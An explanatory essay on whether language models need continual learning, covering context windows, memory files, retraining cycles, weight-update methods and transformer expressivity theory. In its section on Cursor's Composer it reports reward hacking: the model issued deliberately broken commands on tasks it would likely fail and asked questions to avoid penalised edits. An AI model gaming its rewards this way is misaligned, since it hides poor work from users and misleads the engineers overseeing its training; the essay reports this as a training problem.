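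In the same month, Amodei suggested that doing without continual learning might even be safer. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him whether millions of interacting agents would keep the values their developers had given them. Amodei said that all the copies currently share one fixed set of weights, as if they were the same person, and that this has made the problem easier. He said agents that learned on the job would create new problems of alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values their developers intend). He wondered whether countries might agree to avoid continual learning. He remained sceptical of such treaties, but said this one at least didn't seem "dead on arrival".

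*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, raises the common technical worry that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that stays the same. This is a reason to hope that frozen models are enough, but it isn't evidence that they are. A frozen model's behavior also changes somewhat from month to month if it consults a growing file of its own notes.

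### How many working days fit in a context window

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, worked out in 2025 what Amodei's suggestion would require. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, then

15,000,000 tokens ÷ 30,000 tokens per day = 500 days,

which is about two years of work. Nesov thought this more than enough to get from the first day on the job to knowing what one is doing.

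The 500-day estimate assumes that the work is mostly text, as Nesov said himself, because video or a robot's sensor readings would fill the window much sooner. It also assumes only 30,000 tokens a day, which is roughly 22,000 words, or an hour and a half of steady reading. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), an essay that defends a similar view, describes a hypothetical agent that does ten tasks a day and uses 500,000 tokens on each. A complete record of that agent's work would fill a 15-million-token window in three days. To make the window last 500 days, somebody, or the model itself, would have to pick out the small part of each day that is worth keeping.

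The model must also be able to use what is in the window. Nesov did not think it needed perfect recall. A person who read a book a year ago may have forgotten the words but kept the skills, and he thought that would be good enough for a job. It is less clear that having the words in a context window gives a model the skills. Nesov hoped that reinforcement learning would teach models to use very long contexts well. Another commenter doubted that models could make real use of more than a few hundred thousand tokens. Nesov agreed that they could not at the time, and expected the first public signs of failure in 2026 if the useful length did not improve.

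The leading products do not yet have the 15-million-token windows that would hold the two years of experience in Nesov's calculation. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's November 2026 model, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's, of which up to 922,000 can be input. At Nesov's rate, either window holds a little over 30 working days of experience. Windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, but Claude and Gemini already offered a million in 2025, about as many as these models do now.

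### Memory files and skill files

Even a large context window lasts only as long as the session, so developers have the model write down what it will need in later sessions.

An agent consists of a model and a program around it, often called a scaffold or harness, which carries out the model's requests to open files, run commands or search the web. When a session starts, the program copies a memory file into the context window ahead of the user's request. The file might record that the company wants its reports in German and that the test suite takes an hour to run. The model reads this like any other text. If it finds something useful while working, it has the program add a line to the file, and the next session starts with that line in the context window.

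A file that the model reads every time has to be short, so agents keep longer material elsewhere. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of job, such as preparing a quarterly report, and sometimes a small program to run. The model first reads only the skill file's name and a brief description, then opens the rest when a task requires it.

| Text | What it holds | When the model reads it |
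|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Facts and preferences that nearly always matter | At the start of every session |
| Skill file | Instructions for one kind of job | When a task matches the description |
| Documentation | A detailed record of past work | When the model looks something up |
| Compaction summary | The state of a task still in progress | When the old window fills up and a new one begins |

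*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that these files, together with a long context, can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It supposes a window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. If each of ten daily tasks adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them to make room for more. These numbers are made up and, according to the essay, pessimistic, since most notes could point to a document stored elsewhere. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

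Taking good notes is hard because the model has to distinguish what it has just read from what was already in its weights, which a fresh copy of itself would also have. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will respond to a note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory stored many irrelevant facts, and the writer found that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples where it didn't belong.

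The essay proposes training this skill directly. A model would write notes after finishing a task, and a new copy would use them on further tasks. About 89% of the further tasks would resemble the first, 1% would repeat it, and 10% would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The writer had not tested the scheme.

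Some evidence suggests that stronger models benefit more from notes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to memory files improved the model's performance at Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved the performance of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this game, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of battles. The result fits the essay's prediction that notes will become more useful as models become more intelligent. However, the ratio doesn't show how large either improvement was, and a popular game is very different from the unfamiliar science that Byrnes has in mind.

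### How quality falls as the context grows

Patel told Amodei that people notice models getting worse with very long contexts. Measurements from 2026 confirm this, though the decline depends on the task. The GraphWalks test fills the context window with a list of connections between points in a network. In one version, the model has to find the points a given number of steps from a starting point. Its F1 score is 100 if it lists every correct point and no wrong ones. Agentpedia reports these scores for two Anthropic models, taken from the company's own tests. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.

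| Model | Contexts of up to 256,000 tokens | Contexts of up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The newer model loses about 12 points of accuracy and the older one about 18. In another version of the test, the model only has to name the points that connect directly to a given point. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on that version with the longest contexts. It could evidently still find individual facts among a million tokens, but it had more trouble when each step of the search depended on the previous ones. This weakness matters for learning on the job, because an experienced employee's judgement draws on many episodes at once.

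Amodei considers the decline an engineering problem. A company may train a model on short contexts and then sell it with a longer window, and he expects quality to suffer at lengths the model rarely saw in training. The remedy would be to train on longer contexts. Patel asked whether that would leave fewer training examples for the same amount of computation, but they didn't pursue the point. The improvement between the two models fits Amodei's explanation, but it doesn't show that training on longer contexts will work at 15 million tokens.

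A model may also be able to avoid reading everything at once. A commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, in which the long text is stored outside the context window in a small programming environment. The model writes code to search the text and calls fresh copies of itself to read the relevant pieces. This beat the ordinary method even on texts that would have fit in the window. With GPT-5, the typical cost was about the same, but the work took several times as long. However, the method turns the record back into something the model looks up, which is what Byrnes objected to in his story of Grog and the database.

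### The cost of keeping everything in view

Amodei named the KV cache as the main practical difficulty with long contexts. Its size is easy to calculate for Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. For every token, each of its 80 layers stores a key and a value, and each of these consists of 8 sets of 128 numbers:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token.

At two bytes per number, that is about 330 kilobytes per token. A million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes, and Nesov's 15 million take up 4.9 terabytes, about 35 times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs can store less per token.

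Nesov argued that future hardware would have enough memory for long contexts. Most models in 2025 ran on machines with about one terabyte of fast memory, while Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system has 14 terabytes, and he expected data centres to have systems with 147 terabytes by 2028. A single user with a cache like Llama's would still take up a third of the GB200 system's memory.

Reading the cache also costs money, because an ordinary transformer reads all of it for each token it writes. A commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, who had first counted only storage, estimated that $10 pays for reading 85 gigabytes a million times at current chip prices. At that rate, a model that rereads 4.9 terabytes for each token would cost about $580 per million tokens written, compared with a list price of $40 for Claude Fable 5.2.

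The price of rereading text in a context window of the present size is falling fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a charge of $1 per million tokens for rereading cached text in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists $0.25 in September. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.2 a 98% discount on an input price of $8, or $0.16. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps with a full window, rereading would have cost about $1,000 in June and $160 in November. But OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens. It also charges $20 per million tokens to store a cache for 12 hours, according to TrustList, so keeping two years of experience in that form would be too expensive. For now, cost gives developers a strong reason to prefer short notes to complete records.

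### Jobs that have no codebase

Patel's doubts come from the more than one hundred hours he has spent building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He told Amodei that models might choose clips at a seven-out-of-ten level, but that he could not help them improve as he would an employee. His human editors learned his tastes and his audience's over several months, mostly by noticing small things for themselves.

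Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains open language models, replied to Patel in 2025 that this was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought hardly anyone had given a model the context a human colleague would have. He had never given a model everything he had published in his newsletter, although it came to about 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate and would have fit in an existing context window. He expected models to handle such material better in 2026, and their in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation in 2027. He didn't think it mattered whether the result resembled human learning, just as aircraft designers had long ago stopped trying to copy birds.

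Lambert also pointed to the progress of reasoning models on ARC-AGI as a sign that in-context learning was improving. That progress has continued, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark made up of small games whose rules aren't explained. But Lambert limited his claim to jobs that don't need the frontiers of intelligence, and accepted that this sort of continual learning might not produce what others call superintelligence.

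Amodei's main example was programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and that users seldom complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of the work and most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if a new engineer needs six months to understand a codebase and a model can read it into its context, the model doesn't need those six months of learning.

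## The case that learning is needed but can be supplied by retraining

Patel doubts Amodei's suggestion that broad training and a long context may be enough. His worry is more practical than Byrnes's question of whether a frozen model could absorb a science that nobody has invented yet. He thinks a frozen model can't do what a video editor does after six months with the same employer, and that this alone keeps models out of most jobs. Several people accept much of his diagnosis but still expect rapid progress, because a company can always retrain its model.

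### Feedback that lasts

In his essay on AI timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they work. The user of a language model can do little more than rewrite the prompt.

He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written feedback alone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. Here the teacher would send each student away at the first mistake and write down what went wrong, and the next student would have to play Charlie Parker using only what the teacher wrote. No student could do this, however good the written feedback became.

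The saxophone example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because text conveys breath and finger movements poorly but a company's rules on expenses well. Patel's examples from his own work are better evidence. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he replaces those paragraphs with his own. The improvement is lost when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary of their earlier work left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

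Greenblatt replied that something else was holding models back at most useful tasks. At programming, for example, the models of the time did worse than people given only three hours, which is too little time to learn much on the job. He thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's problem with the podcast, but that nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use product.

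In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel explains why this kind of answer doesn't satisfy him. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agrees that one could train for it, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist makes a hundred other small judgements each day. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each of these. His complaint is therefore about who sets up the training and at what cost, and it would lose its force if models could set up the training themselves.

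### A succession of models as the learner

One reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied to Byrnes that whether a language model learns depends on what we count as the learner. A single copy of a model may learn nothing lasting, but a "lineage of models" arguably learns from one release to the next. A cognitive scientist who knew nothing about neural networks and studied ChatGPT as one thing over several years would find that it had learned from consequences, because habits that users rejected became rarer. This learning happens in large steps, one per release, and the developers do much of the work, so the learner in this account includes the company.

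Another reader described how one model could pass on what it learned to the next. A model with a context window of ten million tokens, about what someone who talks as much as a teacher says in a year, would work for some months with all the relevant information in its context. The developer would then add the successful results to the training data for the next model, which would take three or four months to train. The next model would start work with those lessons in its weights and an empty context window.

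The intervals between rounds of retraining could become much shorter. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, commented under Patel's June essay that he expected developers to fine-tune their models weekly and eventually daily, using more and more data from real jobs.

A comment under the December essay adds that the copies could run this process themselves. They might discover that they lack a skill by talking to customers and reading records of failed work, then build practice environments for it and train on them. The commenter supposes that the copies would need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but that tens of thousands of them would be gathering it. If a person needs six months to learn a job, the copies would need 500 years of experience, which 20,000 of them could collect in about nine days.

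The commenter accepts that this fails for skills that copies can't practise in parallel, such as winning a war, because there aren't 1,000 wars for them to fight. The same problem applies to Patel's editor, because 20,000 copies can't each spend six months learning one person's tastes. They could learn editing in general very quickly, but would still have to learn those tastes from a small amount of data.

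Patel himself finds part of this picture plausible. He repeats a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. He expects the benefit to shrink as the number of agents grows, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to learn much that the others missed. He also thinks human-level learning on the job may be another five to ten years away.

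### Where the process fails

*Physical AI* (2026) describes how engineers would run this cycle for robots. They log what the robot does in use, including failures and moments when a person took over. They identify gaps in its abilities, collect data aimed at those gaps and update the weights offline. They deploy the new version only if it passes their checks. As experience accumulates, judging which experiences are worth learning from is harder than getting more data.

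A set of tests can supply that judgement for a computer program, but the record for a podcast clip may contain only a curt "no", which doesn't show whether the problem was the subject, the length or the opening sentence. Patel considered whether a model could turn such remarks into practice problems for itself, and concluded that this "just sounds really hard". Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which he likens to reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse at this than people because their judgement of their own work becomes unreliable when training optimises against it, and because they learn less from each example. He considers both differences a matter of degree and says models are improving at both.

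Training a model on new material can also damage what it learned earlier, since the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual precaution is to mix old examples in with the new. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that the danger has shrunk. He points out that developers already train each model in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if every stage erased what the model learned in the one before. He also cites evidence that updates for different tasks interfere less in larger networks. Transformer, by contrast, describes forgetting as still inevitable and mentions some evidence that it gets worse as models get larger.

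Lampinen's point about training stages is hard to dispute, because every current model is an example. But developers run those stages with access to the old data and time to test the result. An agent that updated itself while working in an office would need someone to provide both. Lampinen also thinks avoiding damage is only half the task. The other half is cumulative learning, where he thinks current models are weakest. A mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts, for example, learns the next one faster.

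### Retraining every five hours

Cursor sells a code editor with its own model, Composer, and retrains the model on data from customers' use of it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the weights, and the company releases the new version if it shows no serious decline on a set of tests. The cycle has to be short because the method works best on data from the version it is about to change.

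Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often than the earlier version's and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

The model also learned to collect reward without doing better work. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the share of replies with edits started to fall. Engineers noticed both problems and had to change the rewards to correct for the weakness in judging work that Greenblatt described.

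Each version of Composer is a frozen model, so no session involves runtime learning. But retraining adapts the product to its users several times a day, so the difference between retraining and runtime learning seems to be one of speed. The product learns an average over a great many customers. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, but the training signal is noisy and takes large batches to show progress, so a version for one podcaster seems far off.

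### Writing a document into the weights

A different approach starts with what a model has already learned in its context window and moves it into the weights. In context distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher sees a document *c* and a question *x*, and the student sees only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ<sub>*c*</sub>, to make this quantity as small as possible:

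KL( *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*<sub>θ<sub>*c*</sub></sub>(*y* | *x*) ).

The first distribution gives the teacher's probabilities for each answer *y*, and the second gives the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they match. A successful student answers as if the document were still in its context.

This takes too long to do after every conversation, so Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the result. This network, called a hypernetwork, takes the model's internal activity as it reads the document and produces a small set of changes to the weights. The changes have a form known as LoRA, in which a weight matrix *W* becomes

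*W* + α*BA*,

where α is a scaling factor and *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and *B* and *A* have a width of 8, the change takes 16,000 numbers to store instead of a million.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the altered model reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its context. The update took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary context distillation. On questions that combine facts from longer documents, the altered model reached 85.7%, while ordinary distillation took nearly eight minutes and reached 74.5%. The altered model also needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, compared with more than 12 gigabytes for the unaltered model.

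A reader offered this work to Byrnes as a counterexample. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they didn't meet his standard for real continual learning, probably because the student is trained to match the frozen teacher's interpretation of the document. If the teacher misinterprets a textbook of an alien science, the student will learn the same errors. However, the method suits Patel's complaint about essay-writing, where the model had picked up his style by the fifth paragraph but lost it when the session ended.

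Repeated use might achieve more, because a model with the first chapter of a textbook in its weights may understand things in the second chapter that the original model could not. Another reader asked Byrnes whether adapters as large as the model would let a group of models develop new fields. Charakorn and colleagues didn't test anything of this kind. They worked mainly with a model of about two billion parameters and asked it about documents it could already read.

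### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training builds the updating into the network. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains how this works in Titans, a design from Google. A small memory network *M* sits beside the usual layers. As text comes in, the system computes a key *k* and a value *v* for each piece of it, and adjusts the weights of *M* to reduce the error

‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖².

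A large error means the input was surprising, so it causes a large change. Some of that change carries over to later tokens, and a decay term lets old associations fade. To recall something, the system runs *M* on a new key. The whole system learns what to store and how quickly to forget through ordinary training beforehand. Training therefore does install a learning procedure here, but that procedure has its own code for changing weights.

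After fine-tuning, Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly on a test that scatters the necessary facts through a million tokens of text. The same researchers then designed Hope, which updates different blocks of weights at different rates. They added such blocks to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had it learn two languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With in-context learning alone, the model forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of updating blocks, it did nearly as well as if it had learned only one.

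Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The largest models built with these designs from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Cost is another obstacle, because a provider saves a great deal by serving many users at once with the same weights and loses much of that saving if every user's weights differ. According to the essay, the first uses will therefore probably be ones where a provider can compute the updates offline and share them among many users, but a more interesting possibility is that companies might pay for a model continually trained on their own code and documents.

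### Notes and weight updates compared

Developers can use both notes and weight updates. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the options on 109 tasks in four environments, using a model with nine billion parameters.

Their agent worked through the tasks in each environment one at a time, making 16 attempts at each. The researchers scored these attempts before the agent could learn from them, so the score measured what it had carried over from earlier tasks. One kind of agent kept transcripts of its successful attempts in its context window. Another used reinforcement learning to update a LoRA adapter, making attempts that had scored above average more likely. The table shows the success rate for the version of each kind that did best on average.

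| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a code library (22 tasks) | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps (21 tasks) | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory (22 tasks) | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries (44 tasks) | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

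Most of the gain came from the context window, which favours Amodei's side of the argument. Weight updates added about two points to the best context method and helped in only 13 or 14 of 20 paired runs. With transcripts alone, the agent wasted less time exploring, but it increasingly submitted database repairs without first running a query to check them. Updating the weights with reinforcement learning restored this checking.

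Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried self-distillation, which is related to the method behind Doc-to-LoRA. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that can see a successful attempt or the feedback teaches a copy that can't. This method alone lowered the average to 27.1%. The researchers suspect that because the teacher had access to the answer, it taught the student to skip the search for it. But the streams of tasks were short and an automatic grader scored every attempt, so the results are weak evidence about months of work, where a context window would fill up, or about jobs where no one grades the attempts.

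### Leaving the invention to a frozen model

Some people argue that it hardly matters whether any of these methods is good enough yet, because a frozen model that could automate AI research could then design a system that learns. One of Byrnes's critics doubts that this would take deep new understanding, arguing that statistics, reinforcement learning and fast software engineering already have well-developed concepts, and that anyone who knows them could easily find plenty of improvements. Greenblatt similarly expects AI research to be fully automated before models can learn on the job from little data as well as the best human learners.

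The argument also applies to people who think continual learning is a hard problem. The commenter who described the self-managing copies asks us to suppose that it is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace. A few years from now, 5 to 15 of those years would remain. If models could write all the code and help analyse experiments by then, research might go about five times as fast, and the remaining work would take one to three years.

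Patel finds this "super implausible". People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn will solve it, however many copies there are. He adds that AI companies wouldn't pay to teach models Excel and web browsing if they expected to have such a researcher soon.

The point about spending is weak, because companies have customers now, and Patel himself says it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools. His main objection is more serious, but an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention supplies. The objection's strength depends on whether designing a better learning algorithm requires concepts that nobody has yet. If the design work mostly takes new combinations of known techniques and many experiments, Byrnes's own account of recombination allows that a frozen model could do it. AI already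 does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, though that doesn't show that models could supply a missing idea. If they could, the ceiling argument might be true of every frozen model but matter for only a few years.

### Whether a closed group of models could teach itself

Retraining meets Byrnes's formal requirement, but he doubts that a closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. A reader of his essay thought that a newly published system for mathematics suggested otherwise. Byrnes declined to argue the point, writing "Time will tell!", but he noted that the system had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

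Byrnes's doubt concerns closed systems, but most of the proposals above are open, meaning that the model gets feedback from outside. Cursor's customers reject bad edits, a test suite fails a broken program, and an experiment shows whether a new training method lowers the error. A company with thousands of copies working for clients would constantly get such feedback, so the copies could learn most jobs even if Byrnes is right. His doubt matters more for his sealed data centre, where the models would have to decide for themselves which new ideas to keep. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but a concept such as the matrix may take decades to prove useful, and it is unclear what score would reward a model for inventing one.

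## What universal computation proves and what it leaves open

A transformer that can write text and read it back can carry out any computation. Learning is a computation, so a frozen transformer can in principle learn. This argument for frozen models doesn't depend on any product or benchmark. The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions limit the conclusions we can draw from it.

### What a single forward pass can compute

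Theorists measure the power of a forward pass by comparing it with circuits made of logic gates. The relevant class is TC<sup>0</sup>, which contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and it is fixed if it stays the same however long the input gets. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

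*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main results. A transformer that answers as soon as it has read an input of length *n* can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, if its number of layers is fixed and its internal numbers have on the order of log *n* bits. The proof replaces each operation with a small circuit and joins the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the combined circuit's depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

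William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved an early version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), attribute it to the transformer's parallel design. The network processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, which lets developers train it on a massive scale, but any equally parallel architecture would probably have a similar limit.

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, is in TC<sup>0</sup>. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably outside it, but this is unproven, since nobody has shown that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit concerns inputs that grow indefinitely. For example, a large enough network could track the five objects through any series of up to 100 rearrangements, but it would fail on some longer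 series.

### What intermediate text adds

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. Any ordinary program can run on such a machine, though slowly.

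By 2021 Jorge Pérez and two colleagues had proved that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they write intermediate tokens. Their proof used a non-standard form of attention and unbounded position numbers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a similar result for a design closer to today's language models. For any Turing machine that finishes within a polynomial number of steps, some transformer can simulate it by writing one token per step. They still had to assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, that a token can't attend to itself, and that the network can normalise selected parts of its internal state. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, a 2026 proof covers softmax attention, which real models use.

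The number of tokens determines how much power the model gains:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| In proportion to *n* | Everything a Turing machine solves in time proportional to *n*, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
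| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of forward passes is probably intractable in practice.

These theorems don't show that any physical model has unlimited computing power. As a run gets longer, the network needs more bits in its internal numbers to tell positions apart, though 40 bits are enough to number the tokens in a run of a trillion steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids long numbers, but its networks have to become wider and deeper for longer runs. Real context windows are also finite. A laptop counts as a general-purpose computer despite its finite memory, but a context window of a million tokens is a small memory.

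Most of these proofs construct a separate transformer for each problem, with weights chosen to suit it. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead constructs one transformer, with a fixed size and fixed weights, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. This is closer to how people use language models. The transformer executes the prompt as a program. It can't have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them, and a finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. If a Turing machine computes a function in *t* steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of *t* log *t* tokens. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, attention that considers only the best matches, and software that always picks the most probable token.

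This theorem is the most relevant one for a frozen model, because it means that a new task doesn't in principle require new weights.

### One machine step as tokens

The transformer that Qiu and colleagues built runs programs for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. It needs a vocabulary of only 23 tokens. The following program adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s on tape A (the example leaves out a special coding that the paper uses for inputs):

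1. Move one cell to the right.
2. If the cell under the head holds 1, go back one instruction.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.

In the prompt, this becomes six tokens: `AR`, `A?`, `-`, `@`, `A1` and `#`. The tokens `A?`, `-` and `@` form the conditional jump, which has one minus sign because it goes back one instruction. Suppose the tape holds two 1s and the head starts on the first.

| Instruction | Cell under the head afterwards | Tokens the transformer writes |
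|---|---|---|
| Move right | Second, holding 1 | `AR` |
| Go back if 1 | Second, holding 1 | `=` `-` `@` |
| Move right | Third, holding 0 | `AR` |
| Go back if 1 | Third, holding 0 | `/` |
| Write 1 | Third, holding 1 | `A1` |
| Halt | Third, holding 1 | `#` |

The slash in the fourth row means that the condition for the jump isn't met. To output it, the transformer must determine that the third cell holds 0, but the text records only moves and writes, not the tape itself. In outline, the network adds up the moves to find the head's position, looks for the latest write at that position, and reads off the symbol. Here there is no such write, so the cell is still blank, which counts as 0.

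Adding up the moves is awkward because attention computes averages instead of sums. After *i* tokens the network can obtain *h*/*i*, where *h* is the position of the head, but the same position gives a different number later in the run. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the network also compute 1/*i* and scale the pair (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*) to a length of 1. The scaled pair depends only on *h*, so two pairs match if and only if the head was in the same place. Their transformer also represents each machine step as a single token that records the new state, the symbols written and the moves.

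As Byrnes objected, the network can do all of this without understanding what the program is for.

### What training can find

The people who prove these theorems choose the weights themselves. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) similarly notes that earlier theory left open whether the usual training methods reliably produce reasoning that extends to problems longer than those in the training data.

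In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) concluded that if a transformer has a fixed vocabulary and a standard way of marking positions, theory guarantees that it will keep working at greater lengths only on problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, even if it writes out its reasoning. So chain of thought gives transformers extra power in theory, but there is no guarantee that a model will acquire it from short examples.

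The trouble comes from two operations, copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. The transformer in the example uses the second to read its tape. Kraus and colleagues get around the copying problem by giving every tape cell its own label, called a signpost token. They also have the model log each change to a cell together with the old value. If a cell started at 0 and the log contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now hold 1. The model can therefore compare counts instead of finding the latest entry. With both techniques and an unlimited supply of labels, their idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length.

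They also trained small transformers with 25 million weights on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, ordinary written steps failed on the longer problems, while logging changes worked at up to twice the training length. On the rearrangement problem, signposts let the model solve problems up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved this further. Signposts also generally helped three existing language models given worked examples in their prompts. But these were open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, well behind the best current models, and the researchers used only 100 problems at each length.

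The negative theorem concerns an idealised learner that sees all the examples up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them. It doesn't show that a particular model will fail at a particular length. A model with a finite context window also needs only a finite number of labels, which can be ordinary numbers. The work does show that the format of the written steps can determine whether a model learns to run long programs, which the universality theorems don't cover.

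*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares how many examples a learner needs when it sees only final answers and when it sees complete chains of thought. Let *T* be the length of a chain and *d* the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the candidate rules for choosing the next token are. Learning from answers alone requires a number of examples proportional to *d* × *T* in the worst case, while learning from complete chains requires a number roughly proportional to *d* × log *T*.

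If *d* is 100 and chains are 10,000 tokens long, there are cases where a learner given fewer than 500,000 answers will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the learner is given complete chains instead of just answers, the factor of 10,000 drops to about 13.

Even that factor turns out to be unnecessary. One might expect long chains to be harder to learn, because, as *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out, one wrong action makes the whole chain wrong. But Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, describe a simple method for which the length makes no difference to the number of examples. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, it needs on the order of

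(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where ε is the error rate the user will accept and δ is the chance that training misses this target. No method can do fundamentally better.

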